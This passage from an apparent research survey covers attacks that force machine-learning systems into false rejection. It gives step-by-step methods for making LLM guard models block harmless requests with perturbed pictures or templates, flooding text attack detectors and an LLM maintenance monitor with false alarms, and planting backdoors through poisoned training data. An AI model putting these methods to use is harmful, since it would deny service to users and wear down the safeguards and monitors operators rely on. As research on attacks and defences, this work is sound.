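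Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span a thousand classes. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 and budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Accuracy | Clean | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
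| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 261.0 | 521.6 | 209.8 | 359.7 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 207.8 | 298.2 |

None of the attacks changed accuracy. EfficientNetB0 has an error rate of 22.33%, so its area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, would be 223 if confidence were unrelated to correctness and 558 if confidence ranked predictions in the worst possible order. The white-box attack raised this value above 223 at a budget of 0.0005 and almost to 558 at 0.005. At the larger budget, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

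On four of the five networks, the black-box attack did less damage than the white-box attack even with ten times the budget (0.005 versus 0.0005). ResNet50 was the exception, probably because the substitute models were ten other ResNet50 networks.

A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, but 0.0005 is only about an eighth of a level. Saving the image would round away a change that small, so the smaller white-box budget is realistic only for an attacker who can alter the pixel values after the system has decoded the file.

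AURC is also an incomplete measure of forced abstention, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence in the ten-input example would leave AURC at 0.044, but the system would reject all ten inputs. ACE reversed the ranking, as its large effect on AURC shows, but an operator can't tell from that effect how many correct answers a fixed threshold would reject.

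### Attacking a trained selection head

SelectiveNet is a network that learns when to abstain. One output, or head, predicts the class, and a second scores whether to accept the prediction. Both use features from the same hidden layers. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two SelectiveNets trained on CIFAR-10 by following the gradient of either the selection head or the softmax score. The selection head decided which predictions to accept under both attacks.

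Selective risk was measured at each network's coverage on clean images, which was 64.8% with ResNet18 as the underlying network and 77.8% with VGG16.

| Underlying network | Budget | Clean risk | Attack on selection head | Attack on softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0005 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 0.56% |
| ResNet18 | 0.005 | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 0.0005 | 0.67% | 1.63% | 1.63% |
| VGG16 | 0.005 | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

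The softmax attack did more harm only at the larger budget, where it came close to the maximum possible selective risk. The VGG16 version misclassified 6.46% of all images. If all those errors were among the 77.8% of images accepted, selective risk would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. The softmax attack reached 8.29%, so the selection head accepted nearly every error. The attack on the selection head got about 93% of the errors accepted. Because the evaluation holds coverage fixed, these figures measure accepted errors, not how often the attacks force abstention.

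Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the class boundary. The two heads share features, so raising the softmax confidence of a wrong prediction probably makes its features more like those of a typical member of the predicted class, which the selection head has learned to accept.

The advantage may appear only at the larger budget because the attack takes a single step. The gradient of the selection score gives the best direction for a very small change, but it may become inaccurate sooner than the softmax gradient as the change grows. The same pattern appeared with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. At a budget of 0.005, attacking this variance directly raised MobileNetV2's AURC to 453.2, compared with 624.3 for attacking the softmax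 score. An attack that recomputed the gradient at each step might close the gap, so these results don't show that a selection head is inherently harder to attack than a softmax score.

### Four calibration attacks

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four ways to break this match while keeping every label:

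- The underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of every prediction.
- The overconfidence attack raises it.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers it for correct predictions and raises it for wrong ones, as ACE does.
- The random confidence attack moves each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence, which makes the altered scores look less extreme.

For an image x with predicted class k, the underconfidence attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

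pₖ(x′) − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ(x′),

the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of its closest rival. The altered image must stay within the budget, and k must remain the top class. The black-box version changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change only if it narrows the gap without changing the label. It stops when the gap is below 0.01 or after 1,000 iterations. The attacker must be able to read the classifier's probabilities but doesn't need its gradients.

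Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network built on attention instead of convolution. They used a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, on 500 test images per dataset. One of the datasets, Caltech-101, is a collection of object photographs.

| Network and dataset | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Mean queries | Median queries |
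|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 46.5% | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 93.6% | 60.5% | 333.8 | 259.7 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 98.0% | 59.1% | 197.5 | 103.0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 40.4% | 118.5 | 62.0 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 325.5 | 273.7 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 92.2% | 49.8% | 169.8 | 88.3 |

These averages limit how many images a fixed threshold could accept. Suppose the ResNet-50 traffic-sign system requires 90% confidence. If it accepted a share a of the attacked signs, the average confidence across all of them would be at least 0.9a. That average was 59.1%, so the system would accept at most 65.7% of the attacked signs and reject at least 34%, possibly much more. Clean signs averaged 98.0% confidence, so it would reject at most 20% of them.

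The white-box version, based on PGD, was weaker in most cases. It lowered ResNet-50's average confidence on traffic signs only to 75.2%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the label stay the same, because the gradient steps that change confidence most are also most likely to change the label.

Detectors of adversarial images were less reliable against underconfidence attacks than against ordinary ones. One that analyses the frequencies in an image had an AUROC of 99.1% against the ordinary black-box attack on traffic signs and 83.0% against the underconfidence version.

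Perturbations transferred only partly between networks. Those that the white-box attack computed on a ViT lowered ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 91.6% to 72.9%. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer with their own underconfidence attack. It pushed a ResNet18's average confidence 69 percentage points below its accuracy, but perturbations computed on two other kinds of network did not make the ResNet18 underconfident.

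### Defences and what they protect

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. They report expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table gives this error for ResNet-50 after the black-box attack.

| Defence | Method | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.606 | 0.419 |
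| Temperature scaling | divides all logits by one constant | 0.643 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | trains on images altered by PGD | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | trains on under- and overconfidence attacks | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | alters the logits to misdirect query-based attacks | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | moves low confidences into a narrow high range | 0.218 | 0.097 |

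Compression scaling has some of the best calibration figures but offers little protection against forced abstention. It divides the confidence scale into 15 equal bins and moves all scores into the top three or four. This lowers calibration error mainly because most predictions are correct and so warrant high confidence. With three bins, every confidence ends up at 0.8 or more, so a threshold of 0.8 would never reject anything, including errors. The operator could raise the threshold to match the new scale, but the system would still reject attacked images first because they rank below clean ones.

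The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNetB0 trained partly on adversarial images. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, its AURC was 144.7, compared with 291.5 for the ordinary version. At 0.005, its AURC was 569.9, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 553.3. They concluded that such training gives no significant robustness to ACE.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it should help. With two classes, uncertainty is greatest at the class boundary, so a network that keeps attacked inputs away from the boundary also limits how uncertain they can become. But their analysis also predicts lower confidence on clean inputs. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, the best output for an adversarially trained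 network is

z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the confidence is 0.77 without an attack, and the attacker can lower it to 0.57. The label doesn't change, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the input even without an attack. Adversarial training could therefore reduce how far an attacker can lower the confidence, while also leaving unattacked inputs with a smaller margin above the threshold. An operator would have to choose the threshold again after training.

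### Whether underconfidence is harder to induce

Cheng and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence. They compared ordinary PGD, which makes a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently wrong, with their own attack, which must lower confidence while keeping the prediction correct. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, PGD pushed average confidence 85 percentage points above accuracy. Their attack pushed confidence below accuracy, but by smaller margins.

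The largest possible gap differed between the two attacks. PGD could change the label, so its gap could approach 100 points if every prediction were wrong with full confidence. The underconfidence attack minimises the cross-entropy with the true label plus λ times the cross-entropy with a uniform output. With K classes, this sum is smallest when the true class has probability (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). Cheng and colleagues chose λ = 5, so with ten classes the target confidence was 0.25. If every image reached that target with its correct label, the gap would be 75 points. The 69-point gap on ResNet18, at a budget of 0.03, was close to that limit.

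Obadinma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the label fixed both when raising and when lowering confidence. They selected images with a confidence of about 90% or 80% and counted the queries needed to change it by ten percentage points. For traffic signs on ResNet-50, lowering confidence from 90% took 11.7 queries on average, and raising it took 98.5. From 80%, lowering it took 9.2 and raising it took 18.6. Lowering confidence took fewer queries on every dataset and with both networks.

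Part of this difference comes from the confidence scale. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% confidence narrows the gap between the logits by 0.81, while going from 90% to 99% widens it by 2.40. From 80%, a ten-point fall requires the gap to change by 0.54, and a ten-point rise requires 0.81. Equal changes in confidence therefore require different changes in the logit gap, and the disparity is greatest near 100%, where many correct predictions start.

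There is some evidence from graph networks that lowering confidence without changing the label is harder than raising it. Dang and colleagues found that the overconfidence attack raised confidence to nearly 1, while the underconfidence attack often failed because changing a single link flipped the label. They replaced the objective with one that pushes all class probabilities towards uniform, and added a search that avoids links likely to flip the label. However, the original failures were concentrated among predictions with a confidence of about 0.55, which a system with a threshold of 0.9 would already reject.

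Forcing abstention is also easier than the goals in these experiments, because confidence only has to fall just below the threshold. If the softmax threshold is above 0.5, a growing perturbation lowers confidence below it before changing the label, so an attacker can keep the label simply by stopping there. Cheng and colleagues describe a conflict between low confidence and a correct label, but it arises only when the attacker lowers confidence much further or when the input can change only in large steps, as with links in a graph.

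## False alarms in attack detectors, content filters and equipment monitors

Most of the image experiments measured how well a detector ranks inputs, so readers have to estimate how many inputs it would reject at a deployed threshold. Three recent experiments counted false alarms directly, in a detector of tampered text, a filter for unsafe pictures and a monitor for ageing machines. In these systems, each false alarm takes up somebody's time or blocks somebody's request.

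### Posts that set off an attack detector

Websites use text classifiers to find spam and hate speech, and some users reword their posts to get past the classifiers. An attack detector is a second model that looks for such rewording. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a site where the classifier checks each post, the detector checks the posts that pass, and a human moderator reviews any post the detector flags.

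RedHerring targets the detector. The attacker adds words to a post until the detector reports an attack, but the classifier still labels the post correctly and readers still understand it the same way. The site then pays a moderator to review the alarm, and the review only delays the attacker's post.

The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to query both models and read their confidence scores. It works as follows:

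1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in its label falls.
2. Go to the word whose removal caused the largest fall and insert a blank next to it.
3. Ask BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, for candidate words.
4. Try the candidates in order. If one makes the detector report an attack and leaves the classifier's label unchanged, stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that moves the detector's score furthest towards an alarm, and repeat from step 2 with the next word.

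Step 1 uses the classifier because most attack detectors work by measuring how the classifier responds to small edits. Adding one word is often enough to cause a false alarm. In a film review that praised twists "to make the formula feel fresh", inserting "more" before "fresh" led one detector to estimate a 0.80 probability of an attack, although the classifier was still 93% confident in the correct label.

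Rusert tested three detectors:

- WDR removes words one at a time and looks for a suspicious pattern in how the classifier's logits change.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and reports an attack if the classifier's confidence in its label falls by more than 0.05.
- UAPAD adds a perturbation that disrupts the classifier on many inputs, and reports an attack if the label changes.

The main tests used four classifiers and four datasets, one of news texts and three of film reviews. Detection accuracy fell by 38.7 points on average for WDR, 62.3 for FGWS and 39.0 for UAPAD. None of the texts contained an attack before RedHerring altered them, so every alarm counts as false. The table shows these accuracies as false-alarm rates, averaged over the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset.

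| Detector | False alarms before the attack | False alarms after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | 24.5% | 63.2% |
| FGWS | 17.3% | 79.6% |
| UAPAD | 23.4% | 62.4% |

The detectors were unreliable even without an attacker. On a site with 10,000 ordinary posts a day, the FGWS detector would wrongly flag about 1,730 of them for moderators. If an attacker wrote 100 of those posts, the RedHerring attack would add only about 62 alarms. Because attackers can alter only their own posts, they would need about 2,800 attacked posts a day to double the moderators' workload.

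Keeping the classifier correct made little difference to the attack's effect on the detectors. On the news texts and one set of reviews, RedHerring lowered the three detectors' accuracy by about 40, 59 and 47 points, while a version allowed to change the classifier's label lowered it by 36, 62 and 49. The classifiers became more accurate under RedHerring, by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack searches for words that keep or make the label correct.

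Rusert concludes that short texts are more vulnerable. WDR's accuracy fell by about 54 points on the two sets of reviews that averaged 20 or 21 words, and by 20 points on reviews that averaged 215 words. But FGWS lost the most accuracy, 71 points, on the long reviews, so text length doesn't explain its failures.

The proposed defence, the confidence check, overrides an alarm when the classifier's confidence in its label exceeds a chosen cutoff. Attacks on a classifier tend to lower its confidence, while RedHerring often leaves it high. With the cutoff at 0.9, FGWS correctly passed 82.6% of news texts attacked with RedHerring, up from 34.9%. That is close to the 83.3% of unaltered news texts it passed without the check. But with the check, it also missed 11.1% of real attacks on the classifier, up from 3.2%.

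An attacker who knows about the check could adapt to it. Someone attacking the classifier could keep changing words until the wrong label had more than 90% confidence, and the check would then cancel a correct alarm. Someone using RedHerring could choose words that also lower the classifier's confidence below 90% without changing its label, as underconfidence attacks do. The confidence was already below 90% in two of Rusert's five example altered texts. Rusert applied the check to texts from the original attack, so the results don't show how well it would work against either strategy.

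Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped less. After Rusert did this, the detector still raised false alarms on 83.6% to 88.4% of attacked reviews, compared with 89.0% to 97.2% before, in a test with three classifiers and one set of film reviews.

### Pictures that make a content filter block the user

Many services built on language models use a guard model, a separate model that screens each request before the main model receives it. The guard labels each request "safe" or "unsafe" and usually names a category such as violent crime. An attacker who makes the guard block a harmless request forces an abstention.

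*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an earlier attack that used text. The attacker has to alter the template that a user's software wraps around every prompt, either by compromising the software or by persuading the user to install a malicious template. To find the text to add, Zhang and colleagues started with a harmful prompt, used gradients to choose replacement words and deleted the least important words until only a short string remained that did not read as harmful. Adding about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, block more than 97% of requests.

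In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that needs no access to the user's software. The attacker slightly perturbs pictures of everyday scenes and posts them on image-sharing sites or social media. Other people download the pictures and attach them to ordinary requests, such as "remove the background", and the guard blocks those requests. This denies users the service and damages their trust in the provider.

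The attacker can't know what users will ask. One method perturbs a picture so that the guard model answers "unsafe" to a set of sample prompts. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, it succeeded 96.5% of the time with those prompts but only 68.7% with new, realistic ones. Other methods ignore the prompt and make the picture's internal representation resemble that of one unsafe image, but they tend to copy that image's textures and colours along with the features that make it unsafe.

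Unsafe Semantic Distillation uses many unsafe images instead. The guard's vision encoder f turns each picture into a vector. Let z₁, …, z_N be the vectors of N unsafe images, x the harmless picture and δ the perturbation. The distillation loss is

L_distill = −log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x + δ), zⱼ) / τ)],

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a temperature. A second loss, L_decision, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" when it receives the perturbed picture with a sample prompt. The attacker uses PGD to minimise

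L_decision + λ · L_distill,

where λ sets the weight of the distillation loss. Each of the 2,000 steps uses one sample prompt and a random batch of unsafe images.

When there are several unsafe images, the distillation loss pulls the picture towards each image j in proportion to exp(sⱼ/τ), where sⱼ is the picture's current similarity to that image. If τ is 0.1 and three unsafe images have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, they receive 72%, 27% and 1% of the total weight. The perturbation therefore moves the picture mainly towards the unsafe images it already resembles most, and the pulls towards features those images share reinforce one another.

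The success rate rose from 38% with one unsafe image to 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared features, which they see as a general concept of unsafe content. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a larger collection is more likely to contain an image close to the starting picture. Their plot of the vectors shows the attacked pictures spread across the region of unsafe images, which fits both explanations.

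The attack was tested on harmless images from two datasets, with ten realistic requests per image that were not used during optimisation. The table gives success rates for one dataset, TextVQA.

| Guard model | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Best earlier attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 64.8% |
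| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 62.3% |

Shi and colleagues summarise the success rate as 78% to 84%, but the individual results at 16/255 across both collections range from 75.6% to 85.9%. Halving the budget lowered success by only about 2 to 5 percentage points, so a smaller budget might also work. Smaller changes would be harder to notice, and 16/255 is large compared with the budget of 1/255 in the first inlier attacks on image detectors. Shi and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, citing sample pictures and a computed measure of visual difference, but they report no test with human viewers.

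The attacker can also choose which violation the filter reports. Using only unsafe images from one category, the attack made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time and as sex-related crime 79.8%. If a provider penalises users for violations, someone who uploaded a holiday photograph could be penalised as well as having the request refused.

All these figures come from white-box attacks, which are realistic for guards with published parameters. Pictures made for one of the four guards fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the guards' vision encoders, and note that low transfer would suit a company that wanted to disrupt a competitor without affecting its own service. Low transfer also protects any provider whose guard the attacker can't obtain. Blocking a request only when two different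 guards agree might stop the attack as tested, but it would let through any unsafe request that either guard missed, and an attacker with both models could target them together.

Simple image processing gave limited protection. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on Llama Guard 3 Vision, the attack's success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with Gaussian blur and 61.4% with average smoothing. The attacker had not prepared for any of these defences. An attacker who included the processing step in the optimisation would probably regain some of the lost success.

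Before the attack, the guards blocked at most 0.4% of the test requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that this rate is low because Shi and colleagues kept only pictures that a guard had labeled safe and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm on the clean picture. This isolates the effect of the attack but doesn't measure how often guards block harmless requests in ordinary use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found guards that blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text prompts selected to be difficult.

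### Sensor readings that force a maintenance system to call a human

In predictive maintenance, software uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer a machine will run, so the operator can repair it before it fails. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies a system in which a language model decides when a machine needs work. A monitor checks each estimate before the language model acts on it, and passes the decision to a human planner if the estimate looks implausible.

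The check relies on the physical fact that a machine's remaining life, counted in operating cycles, does not rise, and that it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. The monitor predicts the next estimate from the recent estimates it has accepted for the machine. It abstains if the new estimate is too far above or below that prediction, or if the estimate's margin of error extends too far below zero. For example, if the history suggests that an engine has 80 cycles left and the tolerance is 18 cycles, the monitor accepts an estimate of 75 but refers an estimate of 40 to the planner.

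Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance using complete records of machines that nobody had attacked. They aimed to escalate at most 5% of a clean machine's readings on average. In a test, the monitor escalated 2.7% of 10,196 windows of sensor data from 100 simulated jet engines.

The researchers then acted as an attacker who can alter the sensor readings within a set limit. They fitted a perturbation to maximize the monitor's implausibility score, and it forced the monitor to abstain on 96.1% of queries. A version of the monitor that used only the last five accepted estimates abstained on 98.8%.

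Forcing an escalation is easy because the attacker only has to push the estimated life outside the monitor's tolerance, whereas causing a wrong maintenance decision requires keeping the false estimate within it. On a typical test window, an attacker could lower the estimate by 67 cycles, several times the tolerance in the example.

Arunkumar and colleagues price an escalation at $45, for half an hour of a planner's time at $90 an hour. At the escalation rate of 96.1% under attack, this comes to about $43 per decision. For a plant that makes 100 such decisions a day, the attack would create 48 hours of work, enough to occupy six planners for an eight-hour day. At the clean rate of 2.7%, the same plant would need less than an hour and a half. The $43 covers only labour, not the cost of late repairs if the planners can't keep up.

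The paper offers no tested defence, but it gives two reasons to think the threat is limited. First, the operator can see that something is wrong when abstention is forced, whereas an attacker who changes decisions may go unnoticed. Second, clean machines escalate at most 5% of their readings on average, so a much higher rate across the fleet is evidence of an attack.

The baseline would expose an attack on the whole fleet almost at once. If 20 engines each had an independent 5% chance of escalating, the chance of ten or more escalating at the same time would be about one in 90 million. But an attack on one engine out of 100 would raise the fleet's rate only from 2.7% to about 3.6%, still below the 5% target, so the operator would have to track each machine separately to detect it. Even without an attack, escalation rates differ between machines, and one engine in ten escalated 7.6% or more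 of its readings. An attacker who forced only a few extra escalations on one machine could therefore stay within the normal range, but this would do little damage unless the attacker chose moments when a delay was especially harmful.

The escalation rate can also rise without an attack, for example because a sensor is faulty or the calibration data did not include the current operating conditions. Recognising an attack doesn't restore the service. The operator can keep sending nearly every decision to planners, or bypass the monitor and lose its protection against false estimates. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest a statistical test for abnormal escalation rates and a limit on escalations per machine, but evaluated neither.

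### Conspicuous attacks and lost trust

The three attacks need different kinds of access, and different people see the resulting alarms.

| | RedHerring | Unsafe Semantic Distillation | Attack on ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | their own posts | pictures that other people will use | a machine's sensor readings |
| Knowledge of the models | confidence scores from queries | the guard's parameters | enough to fit a perturbation to the monitor's score |
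| Who sees the false alarm | a moderator | the user whose request fails | a maintenance planner |
| Clean false-alarm rate | 17% to 25% | near zero, because of filtering | 2.7% |

In all three cases someone sees the alarm, but that person may not realise that an attacker caused it. The claim that forced abstention is conspicuous is strongest for ConfGuard, where clean inputs rarely raise alarms and the planners who receive the escalations work for the operator. It is weaker for RedHerring, because moderators who already deal with false alarms on about a fifth of ordinary posts have little reason to suspect an attack when they see a few more. The attack is also designed to make the detector look faulty. With the perturbed pictures, the user knows that the picture is harmless but can't see what triggered the guard, while the provider sees what looks like a policy violation.

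Antivirus companies faced a similar problem. A 2015 Reuters report, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, describes how unknown people inserted malicious code into copies of legitimate files. Antivirus products began flagging the altered copies, and then the originals too. In March 2013, many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer software. Microsoft's research director took about six hours to find the cause, and his team found thousands of altered files over the following months. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of such files for about four years. Two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of running such a campaign. The company denied it, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

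The attackers altered files that the products learned from, not files on customers' computers, but the incident is still a useful test of the argument. Customers noticed the false alarms quickly, and Microsoft could explain them within a day. However, the companies that investigated never identified the attackers, and the attacks continued. The attacks became less of a problem partly because companies stopped relying so heavily on one another's verdicts. Boris Sharov, the head of the antivirus company Dr.Web, described an example of this reliance to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). His company once sent a testing laboratory slightly modified files and stated that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and within a week about half of all products did.

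A conspicuous attack can also hide another one. Network intrusion detectors alert an analyst when traffic matches the pattern of a known attack. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes tools called Stick and Snot, which read a detector's list of patterns and sent traffic to match them. Analysts could see from the flood of alerts that something was wrong, but they could not tell real attacks from false ones.

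Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore a detector or switch it off, and this could be the attacker's real aim. In Rusert's example, a spammer whose messages keep getting caught sends harmless messages altered with RedHerring. Moderators keep approving them until the company decides that the detector is useless and removes it. The spammer can then go back to disguising real spam. Shi and colleagues expect a similar result when users tired of refusals turn off a guard, so in both cases a loss of availability leads to a loss of integrity.

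Of the three studies, only Rusert's included a test with people. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and judged whether someone had altered the text to fool the classifier. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. It shows that people often reject the detector's verdict on a RedHerring text, but not whether repeated false alarms would make them trust the detector less on other texts, which is what the spammer needs.

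Research on other alarms suggests that people might respond less to a detector that often raises false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises experiments in which operators who experienced frequent false alarms trusted the system less, reacted more slowly and responded to fewer alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from hospital patient monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and in some cases deliberately disabled them.

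The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warning sounds whether the system's reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to comply, and others in which compliance stayed about the same.

None of this research involved an attacker, and people who know that someone is causing the false alarms may react differently. A nurse who thinks a monitor is badly designed has good reason to silence it, but a planner who knows that someone is tampering with the sensors has a reason to fix them and keep the monitor. The damage to trust therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator can identify an attack and explain it to the people who receive the alarms. RedHerring is the hardest of the three to explain, because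 each alarm looks like an ordinary mistake by a detector that already makes many.

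## Abstention planted during training

The attacks described so far alter an input after training. People who can influence training can instead build false rejection into the model. An outsider can do this by adding altered examples to the training data, and the model's owner can do it by changing the training objective.

### Triggers that make ordinary inputs look novel

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later switches on with a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern of pixels. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Most backdoors make a classifier give a wrong label. They move the boundaries between known classes more than the boundary between known and unknown inputs, which an OOD detector depends on.

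*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) introduces BATOD, an attack on OOD detection that plants two kinds of trigger. Out-triggers force abstention by making ordinary inputs look novel, while in-triggers cause accepted errors by making novel inputs look ordinary.

The attacker controls 10% of the training set but has no access to the victim's model. Planting out-triggers takes four steps:

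1. Train a substitute classifier on the images the attacker holds.
2. For each class, compute a perturbation that lowers the substitute's top softmax probability to just above 1/2 without changing the label. No pixel may change by more than 4/255.
3. Choose a few images from each class and add that class's perturbation, which is the trigger.
4. Put K copies of each altered image into the training set, where K is the number of classes, and give every copy a different label.

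Because the K copies have contradictory labels, the loss on them is smallest when the victim's network gives a uniform output, as in the softmax inlier attack. With ten classes, the network therefore learns to give triggered images a top probability near 0.1. If the attacker labeled the altered images correctly, the network would instead learn to treat the trigger as a sign of the class and would become more confident.

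CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker would hold 5,000. The attacker selects 250 of them and makes ten copies of each, which fills 5% of the training set. In-triggers fill another 5%. To make them, the attacker rotates, blurs or otherwise distorts ordinary images to stand in for novel ones. PGD then finds a trigger for each class that makes the substitute assign the distorted images to that class. The attacker adds these images to the training set under that label, and the victim's network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for the class.

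Taghavi and Mirzaei tested BATOD on street scenes with common and uncommon objects (Cityscapes), faces of known and unknown celebrities (PubFig), brain scans with and without signs of cognitive impairment (ADNI), and CIFAR images. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of detectors based on maximum softmax probability. The comparison column shows the result for the most damaging of nine earlier backdoor attacks, and the last column shows the best result among seven backdoor defences against BATOD.

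| Ordinary data | BATOD, no triggers | BATOD, with triggers | Best earlier attack, with triggers | BATOD, after best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 84.1 | 2.3 | 44.2 | 15.8 |
| PubFig | 97.9 | 2.7 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| ADNI | 95.3 | 1.9 | 39.1 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 7.3 | 46.8 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5 | 9.3 | 36.8 | 16.3 |

These results combine both kinds of trigger, so they do not isolate false rejection. Taghavi and Mirzaei also tested out-triggers alone on Cityscapes, where the AUROC fell to 8.4% in one of their tables and 2.8% in the other. Both figures are far below chance, so out-triggers are enough to reverse the ranking. But part of the effect may not come from the backdoor, because an out-trigger is itself a perturbation that lowers a similar network's confidence, and it might also degrade an unpoisoned model.

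Using a different detection score did not help much. With both triggers in use on Cityscapes, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 2.5%, and ODIN had 7.3%.

The contradictory labels also help the attack evade Anti-Backdoor Learning, a common defence that looks for training examples whose loss falls unusually fast. The average loss on the K copies cannot fall below log K, or 2.30 with ten classes, so it does not show this unusually fast drop. The most successful defence in any test removed neurons that are sensitive to small perturbations, but it raised the AUROC under attack on a Vision Transformer only to 53.1%, close to guessing.

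BATOD works less well with many classes. The attacker needs at least 2K² images for K classes, which is 200 for ten classes but 80,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. On that dataset, the poisoned detector had an AUROC of 39.1% even without triggers, so its owner would probably have noticed that it didn't work.

### Backdoors in other systems that abstain

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) had already used random labels in a similar way against classifiers that abstain unless they can prove that no perturbation within a given budget would change the label. The attacker adds a white 4×4-pixel patch to some images, labels them at random and inserts them into the training data. These images amounted to 1% of the clean training set.

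In this experiment on German traffic signs, with a budget of 0.005 and a network trained to make such proofs easier, the poisoned system abstained on 59.2% of signs with the patch and 17.8% of signs without it. An unpoisoned system abstained on about 17% of each.

Random labels do not always cause abstention. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.05, the same training method produced a network that still certified 93.6% of patched images. Networks trained this way classified only 8.8% of patched digits correctly on average, so most of these certified answers were probably wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the training method rewards stable predictions so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary label.

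An attacker who controls all of the training, such as a company that supplies finished models, can avoid this problem by penalising certification directly. In one test, the network classified 98.6% of patched digits correctly but certified none of them at a budget of 0.05.

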